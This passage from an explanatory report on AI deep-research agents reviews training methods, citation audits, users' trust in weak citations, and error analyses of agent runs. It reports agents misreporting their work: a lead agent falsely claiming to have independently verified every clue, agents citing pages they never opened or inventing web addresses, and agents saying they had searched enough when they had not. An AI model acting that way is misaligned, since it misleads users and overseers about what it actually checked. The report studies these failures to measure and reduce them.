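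Zhou and colleagues compared OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, which, unlike OffSeeker, had live practice. OffSeeker scored higher on three of six tests, including GAIA (51.5% against 47.6%), and lower on the other three, including BrowseComp (12.8% against 14.6%) and its Chinese counterpart (26.6% against 31.8%). Live practice therefore seems to help most with hard searches, although the two agents were also trained on different questions.

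Zhou and colleagues also list results that weaken their case. Reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp score of WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 24.4% to 35.3%, but it raised the score of another agent, DeepDive-9B, by less than a point. The gain evidently depends on the model and how the developers run the training.

The main advantage of OffSeeker's method is its low cost. In a trial, 50 steps of reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Zhou and colleagues report no search fees for their own training, but this excludes the live searches needed to collect the example runs. A few thousand dollars may matter to a university group but is trivial for OpenAI or Google, so cost gives those companies little reason to avoid training with live searches.

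### What longer runs add

At launch, OpenAI charted deep research's pass rate on expert-level tasks at different limits on tool calls. The company concluded that the model does better the more it browses and thinks about what it finds. A low limit also cuts off runs early, so part of the improvement may come from just letting the model finish. The pass rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need, so a job that takes people a long time isn't necessarily hard for the model.

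The MiroMind team's *MiroThinker* (2025) treats the number of tool calls as something to scale up deliberately, like model size. The agent can make up to 600 calls in a 256,000-token context window because the software keeps only the five latest tool results. In the 30-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning made runs much longer and raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on average.

We can't tell from that comparison whether the longer runs caused the gain, because the training may also have taught the model to search better. Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of context length better by giving the same trained model a larger context window. Increasing the window from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens raised OffSeeker's accuracy from 34.0% to 56.3% on GAIA and from 3.5% to 30.0% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. On the Chinese test, the gain was much larger than most of the training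 gains above.

More calls don't always help. The MiroMind team found that some of the extra calls added little or nothing, and that long, repetitive reasoning slowed the agent down. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) also warns of diminishing returns and rising costs, but it cites MiroThinker for this, so it isn't independent evidence. Better evidence comes from CRISP, the reward that penalises redundant steps. It cut the number of turns by a third on one test without lowering accuracy.

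In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, longer runs made an 8-billion-parameter agent worse. Long attempts, even failed ones, had more influence on each training update because they contained more steps. The agent learned to repeat identical tool calls, and its accuracy fell as its tool use rose. Dividing each attempt's advantage by its number of steps fixed this. The agent then used tools only moderately more than before training, and its score improved.

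The number of searches after which more searching helps less depends on the question and the agent, so none of these studies gives one number that would suit every request. Google lets customers decide whether to pay more for the longer runs of Deep Research Max.

A better underlying model may matter more than a longer run. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% on BrowseComp. Google's December 2025 agent, based on the older Gemini 3 Pro, scored 59.2%. The test settings may have differed, but the gap of almost 27 points is larger than any of the gains from reinforcement learning described above.

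### OpenAI's move to general models

OpenAI has switched its deep-research mode from a specially trained o3 to its latest general models. The training of those models may now include the search training, though this is an inference that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The switch therefore doesn't necessarily show that the surrounding software matters more than training.

Scores collected in *MiroThinker* fit this explanation, as OpenAI's deep research had little or no advantage over later general models. It scored 51.5% on BrowseComp and 26.6% on HLE, compared with 49.7% and 24.9% for o3 with tools, and 54.9% and 35.2% for GPT-5. *MiroThinker* also describes a trend of developers building search, browsing and coding skills into general models.

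Alternatively, a newer model might reason well enough to need little search training, or OpenAI might still adjust a general model for deep research without announcing it. If search training did become part of general training, Fulford and Tobin were right about its value, even if it no longer requires a separate model. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's results, since Claude Opus 4 may already have learned to search during its training.

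## What outside checks of citations and claims have found

A rubric can miss a false claim that nobody thought to list, so several groups have checked reports claim by claim. Suppose the bus manager's report includes the claim that range fell by 30% in winter, with a link to a page. The page might never have existed, it might give a different figure, or it might give the same figure but belong to a company that sells bus heaters. Even if the claim is sound, the report might leave out the battery recall.

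These faults need different checks. Software can quickly test whether a link works, but a person has to read the page to judge whether it supports the claim, and know the subject to judge whether the source is good. Omissions are the hardest to find because there is no citation to check.

The checks below used product versions from 2025, so the error rates may not apply to the current products.

### Addresses that never existed

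*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial models and agents cited in their answers to the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench.

The researchers' software requests each address. If it gets an error, it looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed and has since disappeared. If there is no copy, the researchers count the address as hallucinated, meaning that the model probably made it up. They don't count pages that refuse automated visitors as failures, because almost all of those were live when opened in a real browser.

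| Product or model | Addresses per answer | Failed to load | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini deep research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The average Gemini report contained about 15 URLs that probably never existed, compared with one or two in the average OpenAI report. Most of OpenAI's bad links pointed to pages that had once existed, which suggests that its agent found them by searching.

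Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini, so the agents' average mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

The estimates could be too high, although the researchers call them lower bounds. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. This error is probably too small to explain the gap between Gemini and OpenAI, but it makes the exact percentages less certain.

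In a larger test of three models with ordinary search, the share of web addresses that failed ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest range, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Invented addresses are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that a model can call before it finishes an answer. The program reports whether an address works, has gone dead or seems never to have existed, and the model can then replace the bad ones and test again. On 435 questions, the share of bad addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A separate breakdown in the same study implies 2.4% for GPT-5.1, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller.)

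The method needs a capable model. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller one, called the program but then kept proposing addresses that the program had just flagged, in one case over 14 rounds. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors also left 10–20% of addresses unclassified. Rao and colleagues tried the method only on models with ordinary search, although there is no obvious obstacle to adding it to a deep-research mode. A model could still pass the test by replacing an invented address with the address of a real page that doesn't support the claim.

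### Claims that the cited page doesn't support

One AI-written investment report stated that Britain's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. It cited the government's page on the case, but the timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November. A reader who skimmed the page would probably have thought it supported the claim.

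The example comes from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, had four deep-research modes write reports on 25 large American companies for the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. They gave the modes detailed outlines based on professional reports from two research firms. One language model then extracted the claims and their citations, and another compared each claim with the cited page.

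The table gives results for the two report formats, one modelled on each firm.

| Product | Cited page supports the claim | Claim is not in the cited page | Link too general, changeable or inaccessible to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 86% and 83% | 11% and 11% | 3% and 6% |
| Perplexity (Sonar Reasoning) | 76% and 81% | 19% and 17% | 6% and 2% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 70% and 45% | 17% and 12% | 13% and 43% |
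| Grok (Grok 4) | 53% and 41% | 34% and 46% | 13% and 14% |

In Haque and colleagues' results, 14% to 59% of claims couldn't be verified from their citations, although they write that the figure is 10–20%. Only OpenAI's product stayed within 10–20% in both formats. Claims with numbers generally had less support than descriptive ones. This is a problem for investors because about four in five claims contained a number.

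A claim may be true even if its citation doesn't support it. One report correctly valued Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion but linked to a press release that never existed. Another correctly gave Amazon's share count as about 10.6 billion but cited an article that doesn't mention shares. The figures in the table therefore measure how often a reader can confirm a claim from its link, not how often the claim is right.

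Human-written reports also have flaws. Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for evidence on claims in professional reports, which often lack citations. It confirmed 76% of the claims checked for one firm, couldn't verify 19% and marked 5% as errors. The researchers looked into some of those errors and found that most came from rounding or conflicting sources. These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for AI reports, because GPT-5.2 could search the whole web for support instead of relying on one cited page.

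Citation checks also can't find contradictions inside a report. One AI report gave its revenue growth assumption as 8% a year, but the forecasts in its table implied about 10%.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of questions. As of 27 August 2025, it had results for 303 questions, 168 about public controversies and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Its software splits each answer into statements and sets aside those that don't help answer the question. A language model then compares every statement with every source the answer lists, whether or not the statement cites it.

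This distinguishes a missing source from a misplaced link. In the researchers' illustration, an answer has six relevant statements, one of which no listed source supports. Only four of the answer's seven citations link to a page that supports the statement they accompany. Some of the other statements are supported by a listed source, but the reader would have to look for it.

| Product, August 2025 | Statements per answer | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | Citations that point to a supporting page |
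|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 35 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

ChatGPT's deep research did far better than ordinary ChatGPT search and much better than its rivals, but about 15 relevant statements per answer had no support in any listed source. The study calls this product "GPT-5", but deep research still ran on o3 and o4-mini at the time, so the result probably came from one of those models.

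Some of the other figures look wrong. Gemini's answers had only 24 statements on average, although DeepResearch Bench had counted 111 supported statements per Gemini report a few months earlier. The scripts that copied answers from the websites may have captured only part of each report. Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 58% of its citations pointed to a supporting page. Both could be true if nearly all the correct citations belonged to statements that the software had set aside as irrelevant, but that would be odd for a research report. Perplexity also had the best citation support of the four products in DeepResearch Bench.

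The automated checking adds uncertainty. The model's judgments correlated with people's at only 0.62 on 100 examples. The software also failed to read about 15% of the sources, so statements that relied on them could look unsupported. The study's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. The ranking of the other products seems unreliable, although the finding that ChatGPT's deep research beat its ordinary search seems safe.

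### How small error rates add up

Suppose a report has 60 claims and each has a 95% chance of having support, which is better than any product managed in the two audits above. If the claims are independent, then

```
expected unsupported claims  = 60 × 0.05  = 3
chance that all have support = 0.95^60    = 4.6%
```

Each claim would need a 98.9% chance of being supported to give an even chance that all 60 are. At lower rates, even a shorter report is likely to contain unsupported claims. The OpenAI investment reports in which 86% of claims were supported had about 23 claims each, so a typical one would have roughly three unsupported claims and only a 3% chance of having none.

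Errors in real reports aren't independent, because misreading one page can make several claims wrong. At the same average error rate, more reports would be free of errors than if errors were independent, and the remaining reports would have more errors each.

Spot checks can also miss every bad claim. If three of the 60 claims are bad and the bus manager checks ten at random, she has only a 43% chance of finding any of them. She would do better to check the claims her decision depends on, such as the price of the chargers.

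### Poor sources

OpenAI's launch page for deep research in February 2025 included a sample report with a table on smartphone use. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked the table's row for Japan, which gave 69% iPhone and 31% Android. The table named Statista and Statcounter as its sources.

Statcounter hadn't shown 69% for at least a year. Statista's figures, which came from another research firm, Kantar, were 63% Android and 36% iPhone, nearly the reverse of those in the table. A survey by a Japanese regulator found that about 53% of phones in use were Android and 47% were iPhones.

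The table would have been misleading even if the model had copied its sources correctly. Statcounter measures web traffic, so it overstates the share of phones that get more use, and Statista mostly repackages other people's data. The request was also vague, because "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use or time spent on them. A good researcher would have asked which the client meant and then looked for something like the regulator's survey.

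FutureSearch, a company that develops research agents, reported in *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) that OpenAI's tool often chose company blogs and pages written to attract search traffic over authoritative sources, and that it gave wrong answers confidently when it should have admitted doubt. OpenAI had acknowledged both problems at launch, warning that the model could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty.

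Haque and colleagues tried to measure source quality by sorting websites into two lists. The trusted list included the US financial regulator, Reuters and companies' investor pages, and the other included X, Seeking Alpha and Investing.com.

| Product | Citations to trusted sites, in the two report formats |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 88% and 83% |
| Perplexity | 75% and 77% |
| Grok | 55% and 65% |
| Gemini | 61% and 59% |

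One report, for example, cited a post on X for the growth of Amazon's advertising revenue, which Amazon publishes itself. Sorting sources by website is crude, though, because a site's reliability depends on the claim. A company's investor page is an excellent source for last quarter's revenue but a poor one for whether its new product will succeed. Similarly, the bus manager could trust a manufacturer's website for the size of the battery but not for the cost of repairs.

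### What reports leave out

Willison (2025) had some great results with OpenAI's deep research, but noted that omissions are much harder to spot than invented claims, most of which readers can catch by checking the references. If the agent's searches never turned up a crucial fact, nothing in the report would show that it was missing.

Comparing AI reports with professional ones on the same subject can reveal omissions. Haque and colleagues found that the AI reports contained nearly all the requested sections, so they looked complete. But a professional report on Apple included forecasts of how many iPhones the company would sell and what they would earn, while the AI reports included only company-wide totals. Professional analysts also routinely gave values for good and bad outcomes, such as $266 and $175 a share for one company, depending on how its search business fared. The AI reports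 usually gave a single target price.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked slanted questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. ChatGPT's deep research gave one-sided answers to 55% of these questions, You.com and Perplexity to 63%, Gemini to 80% and Copilot to 95%. ChatGPT sometimes argued for whichever side the question favoured, even when the researchers asked about the same issue from both directions.

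This test is a little unfair, because someone who asks for reasons against a policy may want only those reasons. But people often put their assumptions into a question without noticing. If the bus manager asked "Why are electric buses too expensive for rural districts?", she might get a well-cited list of reasons and never learn about the grants that would cover most of the cost.

Specialists can also spot what a report on their own field leaves out. Adam Kucharski, who studies epidemics, works on the immune response to the virus that causes COVID-19, where even compiling the data sources is difficult. After trying OpenAI's deep research, he described the output of such tools in *The shallowness of Deep Research* as "a non-scientist's idea of quality science".

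Some omissions probably happen because agents give up too early. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* reports that agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sometimes stopped when they should have persisted, and at other times kept repeating a step that wasn't working.

### What specialists praised, and the time saved

Many experts were nevertheless impressed. Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research* describes a February 2025 test in which 19 readers of a technology newsletter each sent in a hard question from their own field. Each received one report from OpenAI and one from Google, without knowing which was which. Sixteen preferred OpenAI's report, and seven judged it to be at or near the level of an experienced professional.

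More than half of the readers thought a person would need at least ten hours to match OpenAI's report, and four said a week. An antitrust lawyer estimated that an 8,000-word report would take a person 15 to 20 hours, and compared it favourably with an entry-level attorney's work. A mechanical engineer thought an experienced professional would need a week to match a report on building a hydrogen plant, which the agent had written in four minutes.

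A retired architect, Rick Wolnitzek, asked for a building-code checklist for a large school. The agent worked for 28 minutes and used 21 sources. When it hit a paywall on the code publisher's website, it looked for the rules elsewhere and found documents from Arkansas, Nevada, California and Washington. Wolnitzek called the 15,000-word result better than an intern's work and estimated that the task would otherwise have taken six to eight hours or more.

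That was a clever way around the paywall, and the kind of flexibility OpenAI's developers wanted from training. But building rules vary by place, so an architect would still have to check which ones apply to a particular school. The readers rated each report as a whole, so a high rating doesn't mean every claim was correct. A few readers did notice that reports left out recent events, including Donald Trump's election.

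Journalists also had good early experiences. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* calls the product "impressively competent", unlike OpenAI's Operator, which struggled with basic tasks.

The readers estimated how long the work would take a person, which overstates the time saved because someone still has to check the report. If each claim takes three minutes to check, 60 claims take three hours, which still leaves a large saving on a report that would have taken 15 hours to write. But Evans argues that the saving can disappear for a table of figures, since checking every number may take as long as compiling the table. He expects the tool to help most when an expert needs a long report on a familiar subject, where he thinks it could turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours, including correcting its mistakes.

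The bus manager has less to gain from the links than a transport consultant would. She could follow them, but she might not know that a trial on city buses is weak evidence about rural school routes.

The products have also improved since these early tests. In October 2025, FutureSearch updated its criticism to note that ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary search had outperformed the original deep-research tool on FutureSearch's own benchmark. This is compatible with the poor result for ordinary search in DeepTRACE, which tested a different model and measured whether the listed sources supported the text.

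### Why readers trust weak citations

OpenAI's system card for deep research describes links to sources as a way to verify answers. This works only if people open the links, and a study of user votes suggests that they are easily swayed by citations that don't support the text.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, set up a website where people could ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models. The researchers then estimated how different features of an answer were related to its chance of winning:

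```
log-odds that A beats B = strength of model A − strength of model B
                          + β × (normalised difference in the feature)
```

A positive β means that users tended to prefer answers with more of the feature. It was 0.33 for answer length and 0.21 for the number of citations.

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether citation quality mattered by having a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to in about 800 conversations. The value of β was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. In either case, a one-unit difference on the researchers' scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so users seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

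This is a correlation, so people may have voted for answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers were also more detailed or better organised. The test used ordinary search models, and someone who has waited 20 minutes for a report might read it more carefully than a visitor comparing two chatbots. But a long report has many more links to check, which makes it tempting to trust them all.

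Users' preferences for sources didn't closely follow reliability either. Answers that cited blogs and social media did slightly better than average, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. This may sometimes be reasonable, since a Wikipedia article can be too broad or out of date for a question about last night's match.

A polished style can have a similar effect. In March, Willison (2025) quoted another user, Thane Ruthenis, who at first enjoyed how intelligent and full of information the summaries seemed, but later decided that most were "just AI slop underneath". Haque and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Gemini's investment reports, which got the highest marks for quality of the four products, but whose citations supported fewer of the claims than OpenAI's or Perplexity's did.

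Companies that train or choose models using people's votes therefore risk rewarding long answers with many links, whether or not the links support the text. To avoid this, they would have to check the cited pages separately, as DR Tulu's citation reward does.

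## Where in a run the errors begin

Checking a finished report can show that a claim is wrong, but not how the error arose. Suppose the bus manager's report doesn't mention that the buses in the winter trial used diesel heaters. The agent may never have found the trial, read only a snippet about it, or dropped the footnote when it shortened its history. The report would get the same score in each case, but the developer would need to fix a different part of the system.

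A run can also contain errors and still end in a correct answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* The agent had to identify an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A subagent reported that Alexis Peri had given seven, but the log contains no searches supporting that claim. The lead agent then wrote that it had independently verified every clue. Its final answer was the right title, so a test that checked only final answers would give this run full marks.

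### How researchers label a run

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 questions from BrowseComp, GAIA and another search test, XBench. They ran each model in two open frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, producing 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, stretches of work with a single local goal, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed possible errors, then two human experts read the trajectory and made the final decision. Each of the seven experts spent more than 300 hours on the work.

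A span counts as an error if the agent commits to or builds on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent corrects don't count.

This kind of labelling requires the full trajectory, which commercial deep-research modes mostly don't show. Researchers therefore tend to study open frameworks, sometimes with commercial models in them, and their results may not apply to the orchestration in ChatGPT or Gemini.

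### How one false conclusion formed

One question in the study was which fruits in Janet Fish's 2008 painting *Embroidery from Uzbekistan* were also on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later appeared in the film *The Last Voyage*.

The agent correctly identified the ship as the *Île de France*. It then searched for the fruits in the painting and found a text that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons. The text was only a partial description, but the agent treated it as the full list.

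It could have recovered, because it later searched for how the "pears and bananas" were arranged in the painting. But it didn't check an image, and it concluded that the painting contained no bananas and that the question probably described a different painting by mistake. The correct answer was pears and bananas. The final answer confidently corrected the question and gave no sign that the correction was based on an incomplete list.

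### Common errors and fatal ones

Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. Only 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched contained an error, compared with 60.5% of those where it chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote the final answer. Part of this gap comes from how an error is defined, since a bad search doesn't count as one until the agent commits to something because of it.

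The most common fault was a gap in the evidence, but runs with such a gap failed less often than runs with some rarer faults, such as skipping a check, searching among the wrong candidates, sticking with an early idea or misreading a condition in the question. That makes sense for questions with one answer, because an agent can be right without proving it. A gap may do much more harm in a report, where readers rely on the evidence.

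Technical faults are also a poor predictor of wrong answers. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports such faults in 72% of the steps that MiroThinker-30B took on GAIA. Often the agent had typed a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. It still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps had such faults, but it answered only 17% of the questions correctly.

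### Errors inside commercial products

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied five commercial products by reconstructing their runs from what the web pages displayed. It also tested an open system from Salesforce. The study first appeared in January 2026, when OpenAI's product probably still ran on o3 or o4-mini.

The 100 tasks were chosen to produce errors. Seventy-five were the ones on which two open agents had made the most errors, and the other 25 had a detail changed so that no correct answer existed. The rates below therefore describe hard cases rather than ordinary use. The study's four types of error are propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding (PING).

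| Type of error | Gemini | OpenAI | Perplexity | Qwen | Grok | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation: planned steps based on an earlier false claim | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% | – | 0.9% |
| Intent: user requirements that no step addressed | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.4% | 10.5% | – | 28.5% |
| Noise-induced: relevant evidence found but not used (score out of 100) | 28 | 31 | 39 | 24 | 48 | 10 |
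| Grounding: claims without support or with the wrong source | 22.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 22.8% | 27.7% | 32.0% |

Intent errors also include steps that misread the request, but these made up less than 4% of steps in every system measured. To calculate the noise score, software groups similar passages, ranks the groups by relevance, and penalises an agent for ignoring a highly ranked group while using lower-ranked ones. Salesforce's system may score low only because it retrieves less and so has less to ignore.

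The low count in the row for propagation covers only planned steps. Zhan and colleagues also traced links between false claims. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. The software that traced the links often connected two false claims when one implied the other, so some of these chains may be one mistake repeated in different words.

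The researchers could trace such links in only three of the six systems, because the others didn't display enough of their intermediate work. Even the displayed text may be unreliable. OpenAI's first version used a second model to summarise the reasoning, so an apparent error by the agent could have been an error in the summary.

### Finding an answer and writing a report

Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of work. For search, they ran MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini on 403 questions in the same framework and used GPT-5 to label the errors. The table shows their combined counts from four tests.

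| Label | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 198 | 113 |
| Poor queries | 79 | 67 |
| Ignored evidence in the results | 50 | 6 |
| Relied on snippets | 34 | 38 |
| Followed an irrelevant trail | 26 | 5 |
| Stopped too early | 18 | 174 |

The report-writing test used 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's request in 51 reports and included unsupported material in 25. Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and included unsupported material in 80. Both the model and the framework differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

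The labels need some caution because GPT-5 could see the correct answer when it judged the search runs, which may have made failed runs look more flawed. On XBench, it labelled 75 of GPT-5-mini's 100 runs as stopping too early and 19 as free of errors. Since 41 answers were correct, at least 22 runs with an error label still ended with the right answer.

### Settling on one candidate too soon

Errors during early exploration are probably the main cause of failure on hard searches. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled each failed run by the earliest error from which the agent never recovered. That error came during early exploration in about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, compared with about 6% on GAIA.

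Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of search results affects an agent's answer. They built small collections of invented documents so that models couldn't rely on memory. An agent's first search returned one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. However, the agents had only three tool calls in this test, which gave them little opportunity to reconsider.

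A wrong suggestion from the user can also lead to errors. It lowered accuracy by 42 to 44 points in the two GPT-5.6 models tested, which then found opposing evidence less often. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no such drop. Users might therefore get more accurate results if they don't mention which answer they expect.

The usual search loop may contribute to the problem, because everything the agent finds about its first candidate stays in the history and influences the next step. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten steps that followed an unsuccessful approach. With that history, Opus 5 was 15 points less likely to change strategy than with a neutral history of the same length.

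Zhou and colleagues changed the orchestration software to propose up to five directions, explore each in a separate branch and compare the evidence before choosing one. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from making several attempts. The new method needed fewer tool calls than five full runs. It helped less with reports, raising ResearchRubrics scores by one to five points.

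Training could also contribute, because a model might learn to guess early from example runs in which the answer appears before the search has found it. Nobody has isolated that effect, but a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues suggests that selecting training runs for better exploration helps.

### Skipping a check

An early guess does little harm if the agent checks it properly. In another run from Wang and colleagues' collection, the agent had to find a snooker match from a list of clues, including the year the loser turned professional. It picked the 2021 UK Championship final and noted that Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016, the year in the clue. But the clue was about the loser, and Zhao won that match. The agent then spent three spans researching the referee and never reconsidered its choice.

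Making an agent open more pages may not be enough to prevent errors. In Xiao and Yu's test with the wrong document first, MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs in which it opened the document supporting the right answer. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in its 58 such runs. Some instructions to seek opposing evidence led agents to open more of it but lowered their accuracy.

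Rewarding a model only for its final answer could encourage it to skip checks, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a verified answer. This is an inference, though one experiment described earlier raised accuracy slightly by also rewarding reasoning that followed from the search results.

An orchestration system could include a separate auditor. Wang and colleagues built one that lists an agent's claims, looks for support for them in the trajectory and traces which later steps rely on them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 54.9% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 21.9% when the model just read the trajectory. But it identified the first error in only 24.1% of runs. The researchers used it only on finished runs, so it is unknown whether it could prevent mistakes during a run.

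### Stopping early

GPT-5-mini stopped early 174 times and MiroThinker-30B only 18 times. This suggests that training matters, because MiroThinker's developers trained it for runs of hundreds of tool calls, but the two models also differ in many other ways. The CRISP experiments described earlier provide better evidence, since penalising all tool use made runs shorter and less accurate.

Newer models also stop early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents, which do a related kind of search. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs in the hardest setting, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and chose an acceptable product but not the best one. Agents often stated that they had searched enough, whether they had succeeded or failed.

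A run can fail because the model does something the surrounding software can't handle. In *LifeSearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of starting the research. The test software had no user to reply, so the run could end without a report. The same question could be useful in ChatGPT, where a user can answer it.

### Losing evidence in a long run

Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far fewer passages from late in a run than from early on, even when the later results were more relevant. This might be reasonable if the early searches had already covered the basics. The agents also favoured information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent could easily overlook a single page about a battery recall if ten other pages discussed cleaner air.

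The researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce system on 20 tasks to test whether the model was responsible. The preference for early evidence hardly changed, so they attributed it to the orchestration. That is plausible, but they compared only two models and didn't test a different way of managing the history. The earlier experiments with removing old search results show that orchestration can lose evidence.

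Yu and colleagues think long histories also explain why Open Deep Research so often drifted from the request, because the original instructions became a smaller part of the text as the history grew. They didn't test this by shortening the history or repeating the instructions.

### Merging conflicting sources

One task was to determine whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable economic effect on its region. The agent found search results giving $295 million as the direct spending linked to Rapid City's airport in 2023, but its report gave $153 million and didn't mention the conflict. The report also quoted two rates, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, which would give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs for 500,000 seats, but it estimated 1,560. For several other precise figures, the report cited documents that the agent had never managed to open.

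GPT-5 found unresolved conflicts or overreliance on one source in 23 of the Step-DeepResearch reports and 10 of the Open Deep Research ones. Eighteen of those 23 Step-DeepResearch reports also contained unsupported material. Yu and colleagues suggest having agents compare sources in a separate step from writing and giving them tools that detect contradictions, but tested neither. Training rewards could contribute to the problem if a rubric asks for a figure and gives no credit for explaining that sources disagree.

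### Searching when there is no answer

Agents also make the opposite error and keep searching long after it stops helping, which Apple researchers call over-searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were too vague. The right response to these is to abstain by expressing doubt, asking for clarification or explaining why there is no answer.

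Their measure, tokens per correctness, divides the total cost of a set of questions by the number the model handled correctly:

```
cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

tokens per correctness = total cost / number of correct responses
```

If a model writes 300 tokens, reads 2,000 and runs two searches to produce a response, its resource use is scored at 1,800. If it uses that much on each of ten questions and handles six correctly, the result is 18,000 divided by six, or 3,000 per correct response. Correctly declining to answer counts as a correct response.

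o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but its token use kept rising. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, roughly 38 times as many as o4-mini with ordinary search. The deep-research model had its own search tool, and many of the questions were too simple to need a deep-research mode.

Averaged over nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the drop in correct abstention. The other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average.

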